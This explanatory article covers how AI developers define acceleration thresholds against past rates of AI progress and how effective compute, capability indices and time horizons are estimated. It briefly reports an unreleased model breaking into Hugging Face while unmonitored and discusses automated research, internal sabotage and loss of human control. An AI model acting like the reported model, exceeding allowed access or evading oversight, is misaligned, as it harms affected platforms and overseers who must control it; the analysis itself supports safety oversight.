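# Historical Reference Rates in AI Acceleration Thresholds

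## How companies define a threshold by a past rate of AI progress

A safety framework is an AI developer's policy on which model capabilities call for which safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which make the Claude, GPT and Gemini models, each publish one. Most of the rules are capability thresholds. The developer describes something a model might be able to do, such as helping a person with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. It then tests its models for that ability and promises stronger protections once a model has it. OpenAI created its framework, first published in December 2023, to help it spot progress in capability and plan its response.

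AI progress crosses an acceleration threshold when its speed reaches some multiple of an earlier speed. The earlier speed is the reference rate, the years over which it is measured are the reference period, and the multiple is the required multiple. Anthropic's required multiple is 2. OpenAI's is 5, expressed as a model generation that takes one-fifth of the time it took in 2024. Google DeepMind compares progress with "historical rates" and gives no number. Anyone applying such a threshold must first decide how fast AI progressed in the past, and that question has several defensible answers, some of them very different.

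### Why speed is a trigger

Companies set these thresholds out of concern that AI systems will take over AI research and produce better models that do the research faster still. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, effective July 8, argues that automated AI research could by itself bring on every other danger in the policy, from biological weapons to sabotage by AI systems, in quick succession. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) similarly argues that a major acceleration could produce new capabilities and risks, including loss of human control of the system itself, faster than the company's current oversight practices can handle.

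Safety work that follows a schedule can fall behind when AI progress speeds up. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, its general account of the dangers its models pose and the protections in place, every three to six months. If a new model generation arrived every four weeks, the pace OpenAI gives as an example in its own threshold, three to six generations would arrive between reports. Anthropic has a shorter deadline of 30 days for analyzing an internally deployed model once it determines that the model could pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones, but even that is about as long as one generation.

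An acceleration could also begin out of public view, because a developer can use a model for research without releasing it. Safeguards that start at release do not cover a model that only the company's own staff use. Anthropic expects the near-term risk of sabotage by AI to be mostly inside AI companies, where a model could influence the training of its successors and the evidence about their safety.

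Events in the summer of 2026 gave this concern some weight, although they involved hacking, not automated research. During testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models improve.

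Measuring speed is probably also attractive because direct tests of research ability have become hard to interpret. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI research threshold then in its policy, but added that ruling the threshold out was getting harder and took more subjective judgment than it would like. People can at least observe the pace of progress, although it is a late signal. OpenAI calls its speed test a "lagging indicator" and pairs it with a leading one, a superhuman research-scientist agent. Meeting either one is enough to cross the threshold.

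Similarly, Anthropic's threshold also counts as crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at costs within a factor of 5. This factor refers to money and is unrelated to OpenAI's 5. Google DeepMind lists full automation of a research team's work as a separate level.

### How progress compounds

Measuring the speed of AI progress requires a quantity that grows over time. The simplest is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Methods also improve, and algorithmic efficiency measures how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given performance. Post-training enhancements are gains from techniques applied after the main training run, such as fine-tuning, better prompting and tools. Effective compute combines these into one quantity by multiplying training compute by the gains from better methods.

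In Anthropic's illustration, which uses round numbers, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple over a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Anthropic defines doubling the rate of progress as making two years of baseline progress in one year. Two years of ninefold growth multiply effective compute by 9 × 9 = 81, so the threshold is roughly 81-fold growth in one year.

If the reference rate is an annual growth factor *r* and the required multiple is *m*, the threshold is *r*^*m* per year. Doubling the speed of progress from a baseline of 9-fold annual growth therefore means 81-fold growth, not 18-fold, which is only about 1.3 times the baseline speed (log 18 / log 9 ≈ 1.3). Because the multiple is an exponent, small disagreements about the past rate lead to large ones about the threshold. For example, a baseline of 12 instead of 9 raises the threshold from 81 to 144. Anthropic's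 9 is only an illustration, and the company's 2025 estimate for 2018–2024 was far higher, at about 35.

If AI in this example speeds up research on methods but not the construction of data centers, training compute still triples in the year. Algorithmic efficiency must then improve 27-fold for the overall gain to reach 81-fold, which is three years of baseline improvement in one. AI would therefore have to triple the rate of algorithmic progress to double the overall rate. Anthropic also cautions that making researchers twice as productive need not double the rate of progress, because output does not reliably grow in proportion to input.

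Testing schedules also depend on the rate of progress. Anthropic's October 2024 policy called for a comprehensive assessment of its models after fourfold growth in effective compute, or after six months of accumulated post-training enhancements. A fourfold gain takes about seven and a half months if effective compute grows ninefold a year, and less than four months if it grows 81-fold.

### The six parts of an acceleration threshold

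Whether a given year crosses an acceleration threshold depends on the unit of progress, whose progress counts, the reference period, the required multiple, how long the speed must last, and whether AI must be the cause. The table compares the companies on these six points, using version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, version 2 of OpenAI's framework (April 2025), and version 3 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025).

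| Part | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of progress | "AI aggregate capabilities", with effective compute as an example | A "generational model improvement", such as the step from the model o1 to o3 | "AI progress", with no unit |
| Whose progress | Not stated | Not stated; the example uses OpenAI's own models | Not stated |
| Reference period | No calendar years; the fastest stretch of at least three model generations without significant AI contributions to research | 2024 | None; "historical rates" |
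| Required multiple | 2 | 5 | None; the acceleration must be substantial |
| How long the speed must last | Not stated; Anthropic may observe the doubling or expect it | "Several months", sustainably | Not stated |
| AI as the cause | Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling | The model itself must cause the improvement | Use of the model must have led to the acceleration |

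Anthropic's definition is the most detailed of the three, and the table leaves out one of its conditions. Progress must be double the fastest past rate and also double the counterfactual rate, meaning the rate Anthropic would expect if AI had made no significant contribution to AI research. The higher of the two rates therefore sets the threshold. Anthropic's February 2026 policy described the threshold more simply, as compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one, but the company reworded it in April and again in July, so the 2018–2024 wording is out of date.

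OpenAI's unit looks more concrete because o1 and o3 are real models with known dates, but it is hard to apply to later models. An essay critical of the threshold, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, objects that OpenAI provides no working definition of a generational improvement, gives no way to establish that two releases are equal steps, and does not specify how long "several months" is. These are fair criticisms of a rule that could halt a company's work, since two people could agree on every fact about a model's development and still disagree about whether it had crossed the threshold.

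None of the three companies states whose progress it means. Suppose a developer's best model is one year behind the world's best, and the developer catches up in twelve months while the world's best model advances at its usual speed. The developer has then made two years of progress in one, which doubles the rate measured on its own models but leaves the rate measured on the world's best model unchanged. OpenAI's example suggests that it means its own models, and Anthropic's mention of model generations may point the same way, but neither text is explicit.

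The requirement about causes would rule out some false alarms of this kind. Anthropic excludes growth in headcount, compute and general productivity, so a company that catches up by hiring more people or buying more chips does not cross Anthropic's threshold. Automation need only be a plausible cause of a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration, so a doubling that seemed about to level off might not count. OpenAI's causal requirement is stricter. Its speed test is part of a definition of recursive self-improvement, which the company equates with fully automated AI research, so it is unclear whether a fast year in which people and models shared the work would count.

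The three rules can give different results for the same year. Suppose that AI progress runs at three times its 2024 pace for twelve months, that automated research is clearly the cause, and that the trend is still steepening. Suppose also that no earlier period was faster than 2024 and that progress without AI's help would have stayed at the 2024 pace. That pace would be well above Anthropic's threshold. It would not meet OpenAI's speed test, however long it lasted, because that test requires a fivefold increase. Under Google DeepMind's wording, the result depends on whether a tripling is "substantial", which most people would agree it is, and on which years count as history.

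OpenAI's framework also refers to 2024 in its definition of High self-improvement capability, one level below Critical. A model reaches High when it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to those researchers' 2024 baseline. This isn't an acceleration threshold, because the baseline is how much people could do in 2024 rather than the speed of AI progress as a whole.

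OpenAI's published tests also measure skills rather than speed. The self-improvement suite in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has five evaluations, which cover debugging research experiments, optimizing low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware, training a small language model, improving an existing one, and competing in machine-learning contests. Astra scored 78.05% on the debugging evaluation, below the level that OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability. None of the five measures how long a model generation took to build, so they are much more relevant to the leading indicator than to the one-fifth rule.

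### What the companies promise after a crossing

Anthropic plans to pursue ambitious security research, log its internal AI development comprehensively and analyze the logs with AI, assess alignment systematically, make stronger internal attempts to break its own safeguards, and produce Risk Reports with outside review. It also recommends that every frontier developer at this level make a strong argument that its models will not cause catastrophe, whether through theft, insiders or the models' own dangerous goals. Anthropic does not commit to following this recommendation unilaterally. It promises to delay development as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or if it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors can make strong safety arguments and its own protections fall short of theirs.

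Anthropic reported in April 2026 that it had already launched its planned security research projects, although no model had crossed the threshold. The firmest change at the threshold may therefore be procedural. Anthropic must complete a full external review if a Risk Report covers a model beyond the threshold and the company withholds information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk.

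OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet its Critical standard. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends what to do, and OpenAI's leadership decides. OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if a rival releases a comparably capable system without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must acknowledge the change publicly, judge that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stay more protective than the rival.

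Google DeepMind attaches security measures and a safety case to its thresholds. The security measures protect against theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The safety case is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and Google DeepMind reviews it before launching a model externally. In September 2025, the company extended this review to large-scale internal use of models that reach its advanced machine-learning research thresholds.

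In its framework, OpenAI also promises to halt if a model reaches Critical capability in cybersecurity, and that promise has already been tested. In July 2026 several AI safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the hack by OpenAI's models appeared to show they had reached that level. On August 7 OpenAI determined that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached it too. The company paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It also kept its largest planned run on hold, but continued smaller training runs and evaluations. On September 3 OpenAI released Astra with strengthened safeguards, as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

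In practice, the halt was a partial slowdown. This is consistent with the text, under which a halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. The case suggests that crossing the self-improvement threshold might not stop all training at OpenAI.

The one-fifth rule may not last. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the Preparedness Framework to cover training and deployment together. On September 28, it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and that it was working on a framework to codify such practices.

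## Choosing a unit in which progress can be counted

Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind specifies a unit of progress, so whoever applies their thresholds has to choose one. The main alternatives to effective compute are a capability index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standardized tests for AI models) into one score, and the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task would take a person.

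The choice of unit already matters in practice. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to that summary, capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a confidence interval of roughly 1.3 to 3. Anthropic had gained about twice as many points on the Epoch Capabilities Index as it had earlier in the same amount of time. Whether the rate also doubled in effective compute or time horizon depends on how those units relate to index points.

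### Effective compute

A developer can look up a training run's compute in its own records, but outsiders usually have to estimate it. Even developers have to infer algorithmic efficiency from how well models perform relative to the compute used to train them.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses Meta's Llama models to separate the effect of compute from that of better methods. The models in each Llama family differ in size but share the same algorithms and data, so differences in capability within a family show how much compute alone adds. Any further gain in later models must then come from better methods. By this estimate, the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of about 6 per year, with a plausible range from 1 (no improvement) to 50.

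The result depends heavily on which model family sets the exchange rate between compute and capability. Using Llama 2 gives a factor of 4 per year, while using Llama 3.1 gives a factor of 20. If training compute triples every year, effective compute grows 12-fold per year by the first estimate and 60-fold by the second. Doubling the exponential growth rate squares these factors, to 144 and 3,600.

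There may also be no single factor, because a new method might save proportionally more compute in a large training run than in a small one. Distillation, where developers train a model on the outputs of a larger one, complicates the measurement further, because the smaller model's training compute leaves out the compute used for the larger one. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their main estimate, but companies often don't disclose which models are distilled.

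### How a capability index puts models on one scale

A single benchmark covers only a short stretch of AI progress, because early models all score near zero on hard benchmarks and later models saturate easy ones, all scoring near 100%. An index joins old and new benchmarks through the models tested on both. The research group Epoch AI builds its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) this way and lists 41 benchmarks in it.

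The method assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped logistic curve:

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply scores rise as capability passes the difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Only the scores are observed, so a computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, adjusting them until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones, with a small penalty on extreme values.

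Ho and colleagues fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, excluding models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. They gave the program no release dates or compute figures, so the roughly linear rise they found in capability over time was not built into the estimates.

The smallest case that shows the method at work has two models and two benchmarks:

| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
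|---|---|---|
| Model X | 50% | 5% |
| Model Y | 88% | 27% |

The scale needs a starting point and a unit, so we set the easy benchmark's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. Since σ(0) is 50% and σ(2) is 88%, X has capability 0 and Y has capability 2. On the hard benchmark, their scores of 5% and 27% correspond to about −3 and −1 on the curve. These are also 2 apart, so the hard benchmark's slope is 1. Its difficulty is 3, because Y's capability of 2 is 1 below it. If a new model, Z, takes only the hard benchmark and scores 73%, its capability is 4, because σ(1) is 73% and 4 is 1 above the benchmark's difficulty.

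If the three models came out a year apart, progress was steady at 2 units per year. But suppose X had scored 12% on the hard benchmark instead of 5%. The gap between X and Y on that benchmark would be 1 on the curve instead of 2, so the slope would be 0.5, the difficulty 4, and Z's capability 6. Progress would then appear to have doubled, from 2 units per year to 4, only because the oldest model scored seven percentage points higher. A fit with hundreds of models is much less sensitive to a single score. Still, Ho and colleagues suspected that they had overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models had yet done well.

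The starting point and the unit are conventions. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an old commonsense benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* instead set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, at its medium setting, at 150. Scores of 30 and 50 would have worked just as well, so the index does not show that GPT-5 is 15% better. Changing the starting point or the unit does not change the ratio between two yearly gains, and an acceleration threshold requires only that ratio.

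Two models in Epoch AI's data illustrate the size of an ECI point. GPT-5 nano, at its high setting, has an ECI of 138.8 and scores 8% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. GPT-5 mini, at its medium setting, has an ECI of 142.0 and scores 19%.

The choice of benchmarks affects the result, because different companies' models are good at different things. Claude models did better than Ho and colleagues' index predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. Adding coding benchmarks would therefore tend to raise Claude's scores on the index. Even splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its weight.

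Saturation can also hide a large gain until someone writes harder tests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes an index of cybersecurity benchmarks only. Some observers had thought OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, partly because both scored near the maximum on many of the tests then in use. With newer and harder benchmarks included, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13) and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Someone applying a threshold before those benchmarks existed would have missed much of the gap.

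### How METR fits a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR first pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages their successful times (using the geometric mean) to get each task's length. If nobody has completed a task, METR relies on an expert's estimate. A model then attempts every task several times, passing or failing each time, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

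probability of success = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

In this formula, *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon, the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. The equation is nearly the same as the index's, with log *h* as the capability and log *t* as the difficulty, but here difficulty comes from timing people rather than from models' scores.

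The horizon measures how hard a task is, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against reading it as how long a model can work alone. The people METR times are new to each project, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours. An employee who knew the code might need much less time.

An estimated time horizon can be badly wrong when few tasks are of the relevant length. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's original suite had only 14 tasks of between one and four hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on nearly 60% of those lasting one to two hours, yet its estimated 50% horizon was 59 minutes. It solved none of the tasks lasting two to four hours, and those failures lowered the whole fitted curve.

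As models have improved, the shortage of tasks has moved to longer ones. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* explains that tasks a model completes about half the time help most in estimating its time horizon, because near-certain successes and failures add little information. In a March note, METR (2026) counted about 230 tasks in its suite, none longer than 30 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than twice the length of any task in the suite.

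Small changes also affect such estimates in odd ways. When METR replaced Opus 4.6's occasional failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The better record on short tasks made the fitted curve steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public lowered the horizon to about 7 hours.

A threshold about speed depends on the growth rate, and comparing two neighboring models is almost useless for estimating it because their measured horizons are so uncertain. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 4.9 hours, and Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months later. Horizons were doubling every 21 months if the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was 5.3 hours, and every three weeks if it was 66 hours. Including the uncertainty about Opus 4.5 would widen this range.

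The trend across many models is much more certain than any one model's time horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount does not affect how fast horizons grow. The analysis could not rule out that METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which might also bias the doubling time.

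Changing the tasks makes a larger difference. When METR (2026) introduced a new task suite in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, though the models were mostly the same. Someone who took the reference rate from the old suite and the current rate from the new one would find a 26% speedup, almost all of it due to the change in tasks.

METR has since warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's capability update of November 2026, includes diagnostics for time horizons and METR's own index, the MCI. Measuring horizons at a higher success rate would make the shortage of tasks worse. METR (2026) estimated that measuring a horizon at 99% success would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths.

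### What "double the rate" means in each unit

The squaring rule for effective compute also holds for time horizons, since they too grow exponentially. If a one-hour horizon normally triples in a year, doubling the growth rate would bring it to 9 hours. Doubling the growth factor would bring it to 6 hours, and doubling the gain in hours would bring it to 5.

Counting in hours also leads to strange conclusions. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* observes that, by this measure, the roughly seven hours added to the horizon between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were a bigger advance than everything in the history of computing up to Opus 4.5. Growth factors avoid this problem. *METR Time Horizons* put growth at about 3-fold per year before 2024 and 10-fold at the start of 2026. Although the factor more than tripled, the exponential growth rate only slightly more than doubled,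 because two 3-fold increases make a 9-fold one.

Squaring the annual growth factor halves the doubling time. For an index that rises in a straight line, doubling the rate means gaining twice as many points per year. Ho and colleagues' index rose by 0.55 units per year for the best models, and their published formulas relating it to compute and time horizons allow a comparison between these measures.

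| Unit | One year at the reference rate | One year at double the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Capability index (Ho and colleagues' scale) | 0.55 units | 1.1 units |
| Effective compute | about 26-fold | about 700-fold |
| Time horizon | about 7.6-fold, doubling every 4 months | about 58-fold, doubling every 2 months |

(Ho and colleagues' main text gives a doubling time of about five months, but their formula yields about four.)

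All three rows describe the same speedup, because in the formulas the index rises with the logarithm of the other two quantities. For compute, capability equals *k* log *F* + *b*, where *F* is training compute, *k* is the gain from more compute, and *b* is the contribution of better methods. This equals *k* log *E*, where *E* is effective compute. If *k* is constant, doubling the growth rate of log *E* doubles the points gained per year, and vice versa.

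The table also shows which units would still work during an acceleration. At double the rate, a 12-hour horizon would pass 30 hours, the limit of METR's March suite, in less than three months. At OpenAI's fivefold rate, it would reach about 150 hours in three months. Anyone checking either company's threshold with time horizons would need a supply of very long tasks that had been timed before the acceleration began.

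### When the units part

The link between the index and effective compute is partly an assumption. Ho and colleagues held *k* constant and attributed any gains that compute did not explain to better methods, although *k* ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 across their Llama families. If a new method raised *k* by 50%, each further tenfold increase in compute would add 50% more points, so the index would rise 1.5 times as fast even if compute kept growing at the same rate.

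The link with time horizons has better support, because METR times its tasks separately. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula on about 60% of the models that had both measurements and tested it on the rest. The index accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with 75% for scores on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions.

Two units that fit each other closely overall can still diverge over part of the range. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

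Measuring progress by time horizon could hide a real acceleration if some increases in horizon take more improvement than others. Suppose a tenfold increase takes twice as much improvement above 30 minutes as below it. If models improved twice as fast once they passed 30 minutes, their horizons would still grow at the old rate, and a threshold based on horizon growth would not be met. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was already near one hour in early 2025, so most reference rates come from the years when models were still below 30 minutes.

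The clearest speedup on record, in 2024, is roughly the same size in different units. Ho and colleagues estimated it at 1.95 times the earlier rate on their index, and compared this with a fall in the time-horizon doubling time from about seven months to four, or 1.75 times. Epoch AI found an acceleration in three metrics but none in WeirdML, a benchmark that allows models no external tools. The three mostly cover programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Epoch had only about a year of earlier WeirdML data and might have missed a change there, but the speedup may also have been limited to fewer kinds of task than the index suggests.

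### Are equal steps equal progress?

A slope ratio of 2 means twice the progress only if every point on the index represents the same amount of progress. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no one knows whether this is true. In the two-model example, going from 27% to 50% on the hard benchmark counts as one unit, and going from 50% to 88% counts as two. These values come from the logistic curve, which Epoch chose because it is conventional and simple. The choice is hard to test because a straight line with a floor and a ceiling fits the benchmark data almost equally well.

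The essay regards the shape of the curve as a fairly minor problem. Even replacing every ECI value with the model's rank barely changes the picture, since the two have a correlation of about 0.97. The more serious objection is that the index measures how well models answer benchmark questions, and the same gain on the index could reflect a larger gain in capability at some points on the scale than at others. On the index, the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 was perhaps twice the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4, but many people found the earlier jump more impressive. Ho and colleagues suggested that the sparse data on early models might explain this, or the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

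The essay applies the same objection to the 2024 speedup. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived at about the same time as many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. If the new tests favored the strengths of the new models, the index would have risen faster even if the underlying pace had not changed. METR's suite also combines very short tasks with longer ones that resemble chains of them, so its trend could have steepened for a similar reason. The agreement between the index and METR's trend would then be weaker evidence than it looks. The essay calls its own case for this "far from conclusive".

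According to the essay, Epoch replies that many things people care about may not rise evenly with the ECI, but maintains that the index is linear in capability, at least in the sense of how impressive a model is, and that a change in its trend means a real change in speed. The claim of linearity is hard to accept when the GPT comparison goes against people's impressions. The index's steady relationship with the logarithm of compute within each Llama family is better support, because compute is a physical quantity that does not depend on anyone's choice of curve. However, this evidence covers only three families of four models each.

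Part of the assumption can be tested. If all benchmarks had the same slope, the gap between two models would be the same on every benchmark when measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer), as it is for X and Y when X scores 5% on the hard one. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter, treats conditions of this kind as testable on AI models. Its caveats include that the choice of curve is free and that there may be more than one kind of ability. Real benchmarks don't all have the same slope, so the ECI needs a separate one for each.

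Acceleration thresholds are especially sensitive to whether a point represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. The best models pass each level of capability only once, so the year under test always covers a higher range than the reference period did. I expect any difference in what a point represents to matter most for results close to the required multiple.

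## Calculating the reference rate: Anthropic's figure of 35 times a year

In a footnote to its October 2024 policy, Anthropic estimated that the effective compute of the world's most capable model grew about 35-fold per year on average from early 2018 to early 2024. It used this as the past rate of progress, so the threshold was 35², or roughly 1,000-fold growth in one year.

The 35 is the product of three annual growth factors:

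| Component | Growth per year | Basis in the footnote |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4.2-fold | Link to a study by Epoch AI |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 2.8-fold | Link to another study by Epoch AI |
| Post-training enhancements | 3-fold | "Informal estimate" |

The exact product is 35.28, and its square is about 1,245. Rounding this to 1,000 makes little difference, because at 35.28-fold per year, 1,000-fold growth takes 1.94 years, about three weeks short of two years.

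Anthropic repeated the figure and the footnote in March 2025 and left them unchanged in its May 2025 update. It replaced the figure in 2026, but anyone who sets a threshold in effective compute still has to do a similar calculation.

### Training compute: 4.2 times a year

The 4.2 comes from Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, which uses compute estimates for 333 notable AI models released between 2010 and May 2024. Epoch counted a model as frontier if its training compute was among the ten largest at its release, and fitted a trend to the logarithm of the frontier models' compute. Their compute grew 5.3-fold per year over the whole period, but growth slowed around 2018. The rate after the slowdown is 4.2, with a 90% confidence interval of 3.6 to 4.9. If the other two factors stay fixed, this interval puts the threshold between about 910 and 1,690.

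Epoch left out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing programs that used most of their training compute to simulate games, because they are not typical of modern machine learning. Both used so much compute for their time that including them raises the starting point of the trend and makes later growth look slower, which lowers the rate after 2018 to 3.3 and the threshold to about 770. Excluding them is sensible, but it means a judgment about two programs changes the threshold by more than a third. Epoch was not confident in its interpretation of the trend and recommended 4 to 5 as a summary.

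Anthropic's definition refers to the world's most capable model, while Epoch's rate describes the ten largest. The difference seems to matter little. Epoch estimated that OpenAI used 3 × 10²³ operations to train GPT-3, released in May 2020, and 2 × 10²⁵ to train GPT-4, released in March 2023, an increase of about 4.5-fold per year.

Later estimates are slightly higher. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts growth in training compute at about 5-fold per year for the most compute-intensive models. Epoch AI gives the same figure for frontier language models since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6. A factor of 5 would raise the threshold to about 1,760. A separate Epoch AI analysis of what drives the growth found similar rates for the top 5, 10 and 15 models, and for starting years from 2017 to 2019. Training compute is therefore the best supported of the three factors.

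### Algorithmic efficiency: 2.8 times a year

Anthropic links to Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* for the 2.8 figure. This is a summary of a paper of the same name by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8 months. A year contains 1.5 such periods, so efficiency grows by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, each year.

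The 95% confidence interval for the halving time runs from 5 to 14 months. Halving every 5 months means 5.3-fold growth per year and a threshold of about 4,400. Halving every 14 months means 1.8-fold growth per year and a threshold of about 520. The top of this threshold range is more than eight times the bottom, compared with less than twice for training compute.

The study inferred these gains from 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, most of them described in published papers. Researchers had tested each one on WikiText or Penn Treebank, two standard collections of text. The measure of performance was loss, which is lower when a model predicts the next piece of text better. The analysis started from a known scaling law:

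*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *L* is the loss, *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model), *D* is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants. A larger model or more data lowers the loss. The researchers represented better methods by assuming that *effective* size and *effective* data grow by a fixed percentage each year, even if the actual amounts stay the same. Training compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, so gains in effective size and effective data multiply. If each doubled every 16 months, effective compute would double every 8 months.

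The researchers compared about 90 versions of this model by how well each predicted results left out of the fit. Their preferred version gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with an interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Combining the ten best versions gave 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. Much of the uncertainty therefore comes from the choice of equation, and the interval of 5 to 14 months does not include that uncertainty.

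When Ho and colleagues published the paper at NeurIPS, they still reported a halving about every 8 months, but with a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. Taken literally, that interval puts Anthropic's threshold between about 340 and 650,000. Ho and colleagues were skeptical of the fastest rates, which imply that efficiency grows 64-fold in a year. Their preferred version now gave 6.1 months, or 3.9-fold growth per year, which would make the threshold about 2,400. Anthropic kept the 2.8 in its 2025 policies, which was defensible because the headline estimate had not changed, but it did not indicate there how uncertain the estimate was.

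Newer estimates of algorithmic progress mostly lie between 2- and 6-fold per year, but they are less independent than they look. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2- to 6-fold and attributes the range to a 2024 study. Halving times of 14.3 and 4.5 months convert to almost exactly these numbers, so this is probably the same estimate again. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post from February 2026, lists a guess of about 4-fold in 2025 by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and an estimate of about 3-fold based on the prices of open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware. The capability index that Ho and colleagues built in 2025 gives about 6-fold. If Anthropic had used Amodei's figure, the threshold would have been about 2,500, though he was describing 2025 and not the average since 2018.

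### Efficiency gains from a few innovations

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found evidence that methods improve unevenly and benefit some developers more than others, contrary to what a single growth factor suggests. They removed improvements from a small language model, one or several at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 10. Adding others from the literature brought the reduction to less than a factor of 100, far below the factor of 22,000 that Ho and colleagues had estimated for about a decade of progress.

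Comparing designs at different scales revealed most of the missing gain. The transformer, the network design behind almost all current language models, replaced an older design called the LSTM after 2017. In experiments, the transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a better one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023 gives a 352-fold gain from the switch. A 2022 finding about how to divide compute between a larger model and more data added another 3.7-fold. The improvements whose benefit did not depend on scale contributed 2.6-fold in total. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360-fold, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of that on a logarithmic scale.

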